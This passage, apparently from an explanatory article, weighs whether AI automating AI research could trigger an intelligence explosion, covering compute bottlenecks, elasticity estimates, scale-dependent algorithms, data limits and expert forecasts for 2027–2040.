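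However, a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would surely duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and the returns stay the same, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 23 months. That is still extremely quick, so the time depends less on λ than on whether the returns stay above 1 with fixed hardware.

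### Experiments need chips

Chan's team estimates that AI running on OpenAI's computers could do the work of at least two million people if it matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. But these AI researchers would have to share the company's remaining chips for their experiments, just as the workshop's toolmakers share one test bench.

AI companies already use a great deal of computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and only 10 percent into the final training of the models it released.

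Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and people for one-third. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of researchers would raise total effort by only 26 percent. Every central estimate of the returns would then fall by two-thirds, and even the one for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63.

That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between researchers and computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing by planning their experiments better, and an intelligence explosion is possible. If it is below 1, progress in their model could accelerate only if it would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

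One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the companies responded by buying more computing per employee. The estimate was 2.58 based on the total amount of computing, but −0.10, effectively zero, based on how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models.

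An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory with a fixed staff buys 100 units of computing at $1 each. An experiment on a model close to its largest needs 10 units, so the laboratory can run ten, at $10 each. Years later, a unit costs 10 cents, but the largest models have grown and such an experiment needs 1,000 units. The laboratory now buys 10,000 units and still runs ten experiments, at $100 each.

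The elasticity depends on whether we count units or experiments. The price of a unit fell to a tenth and the laboratory bought 100 times as many, so the elasticity is 2 and the laboratory seems to have switched readily to the cheaper input. But the price of an experiment rose tenfold and the laboratory still ran just as many per researcher, so by this count the elasticity is zero and the laboratory seems unable to do without them.

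The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they can, total computing is the right measure, but if experiments have to grow with the largest models, the right measure is the number of large experiments. Whitfill and Wu don't settle this, and they have only 27 yearly observations from four companies. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 suggests a very different ratio, although the two sources may define research computing differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort their results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

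One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, so neither limits the other. But the company can also use the gain to train a more capable model, and if useful experiments have to scale up with that model, each one needs as much compute as before.

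AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. Developers already use small training runs to predict how larger ones will turn out. If AI kept improving these predictions, the same chips would produce more and more useful results. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for such predictions but assumes that their quality stays constant.

Software progress might speed up greatly even with a computing bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The formula for weak links gives about the same result if researchers and computing each account for half of the spending. At an elasticity of 0.5, however, progress would only double in speed. So the bottleneck could matter a great deal or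 very little, depending on the elasticity.

### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Another objection is that better algorithms might help only when companies also train larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined this in 2025 by retraining older kinds of models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. For example, the Transformer saves a great deal of computing in large runs but fairly little in small ones.

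This is the very low estimate in Tadepalli's average. It also weakens the case for the 15 percent threshold, which assumes that better algorithms are interchangeable with more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = computing × (the smaller of algorithm quality and computing)

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing. Improving its algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving them from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. If real AI worked this way, even a large number of AI researchers with fixed hardware would soon run out of useful things to discover.

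Another possible explanation for past progress, according to the economists, is that developers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more computing every year. If hardware were fixed, they would have reason to look for other algorithms, as university researchers with small budgets already do. Gundlach's results come from a period when computing was growing, so we can't infer from them what researchers would find if it stopped growing.

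Some evidence from small models supports this reply. By the economists' figures, better algorithms made training a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, 700 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026. That is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year for a model that is tiny by today's standards. The 33-fold speedup in the NanoGPT contest also supports the reply, although the recent gains there were harder to find. Small models leave room for a lot of progress, though perhaps not enough to sustain acceleration for long.

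Data could run short as well. According to Chan's team, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, as it can in much of AI research. In fields such as biology, progress may have to wait for results from the real world.

### What forecasters expect

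Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median AI expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave an 8 percent chance.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a bolder forecast in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He saw at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He put the chance of this by 2027 at 30 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. ForkLog reports that he said if it doesn't happen by the end of 2028, the current approach to AI probably has a flaw that people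 will have to fix.

Erdil has long been more sceptical. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he and Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and didn't consider an intelligence explosion plausible, though they did expect the economy to double every year or two. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

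| Date | Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI experts | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| August 2025 | Superforecasters | The same | 8% |
| May 2026 | Clark | AI can build its successor without people by the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
| November 2026 | Erdil | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | about 20% |

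These forecasts concern different events, so they conflict less than they appear to. Clark forecasts automation, which could arrive without acceleration. Effective compute could grow three times as fast just because companies buy more chips. But Clark and Erdil do disagree about when full automation will arrive, since Erdil's median is more than ten years after Clark's date.

We will know by the end of 2028 whether Clark was right about automation, but testing for acceleration requires information that companies mostly keep private. Tadepalli considers the efficiency of leading models the most valuable thing to measure, because it accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the simulations. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes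 from AI.

A company could measure x directly by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others, with the same chips for experiments. If a one-point improvement made the teams 3 percent more productive, the loop would almost certainly be too weak to sustain itself. If it made them 20 percent more productive, the loop would probably be above the threshold, at least for now.

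Ho and Whitfill suggest testing whether computing is a bottleneck by giving researchers different computing budgets at random and comparing how many improvements they find. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, though this would be very expensive on the largest models. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If the managers thought doubling the researchers alone would help almost as much as doubling both, the case for a bottleneck would be considerably weaker.
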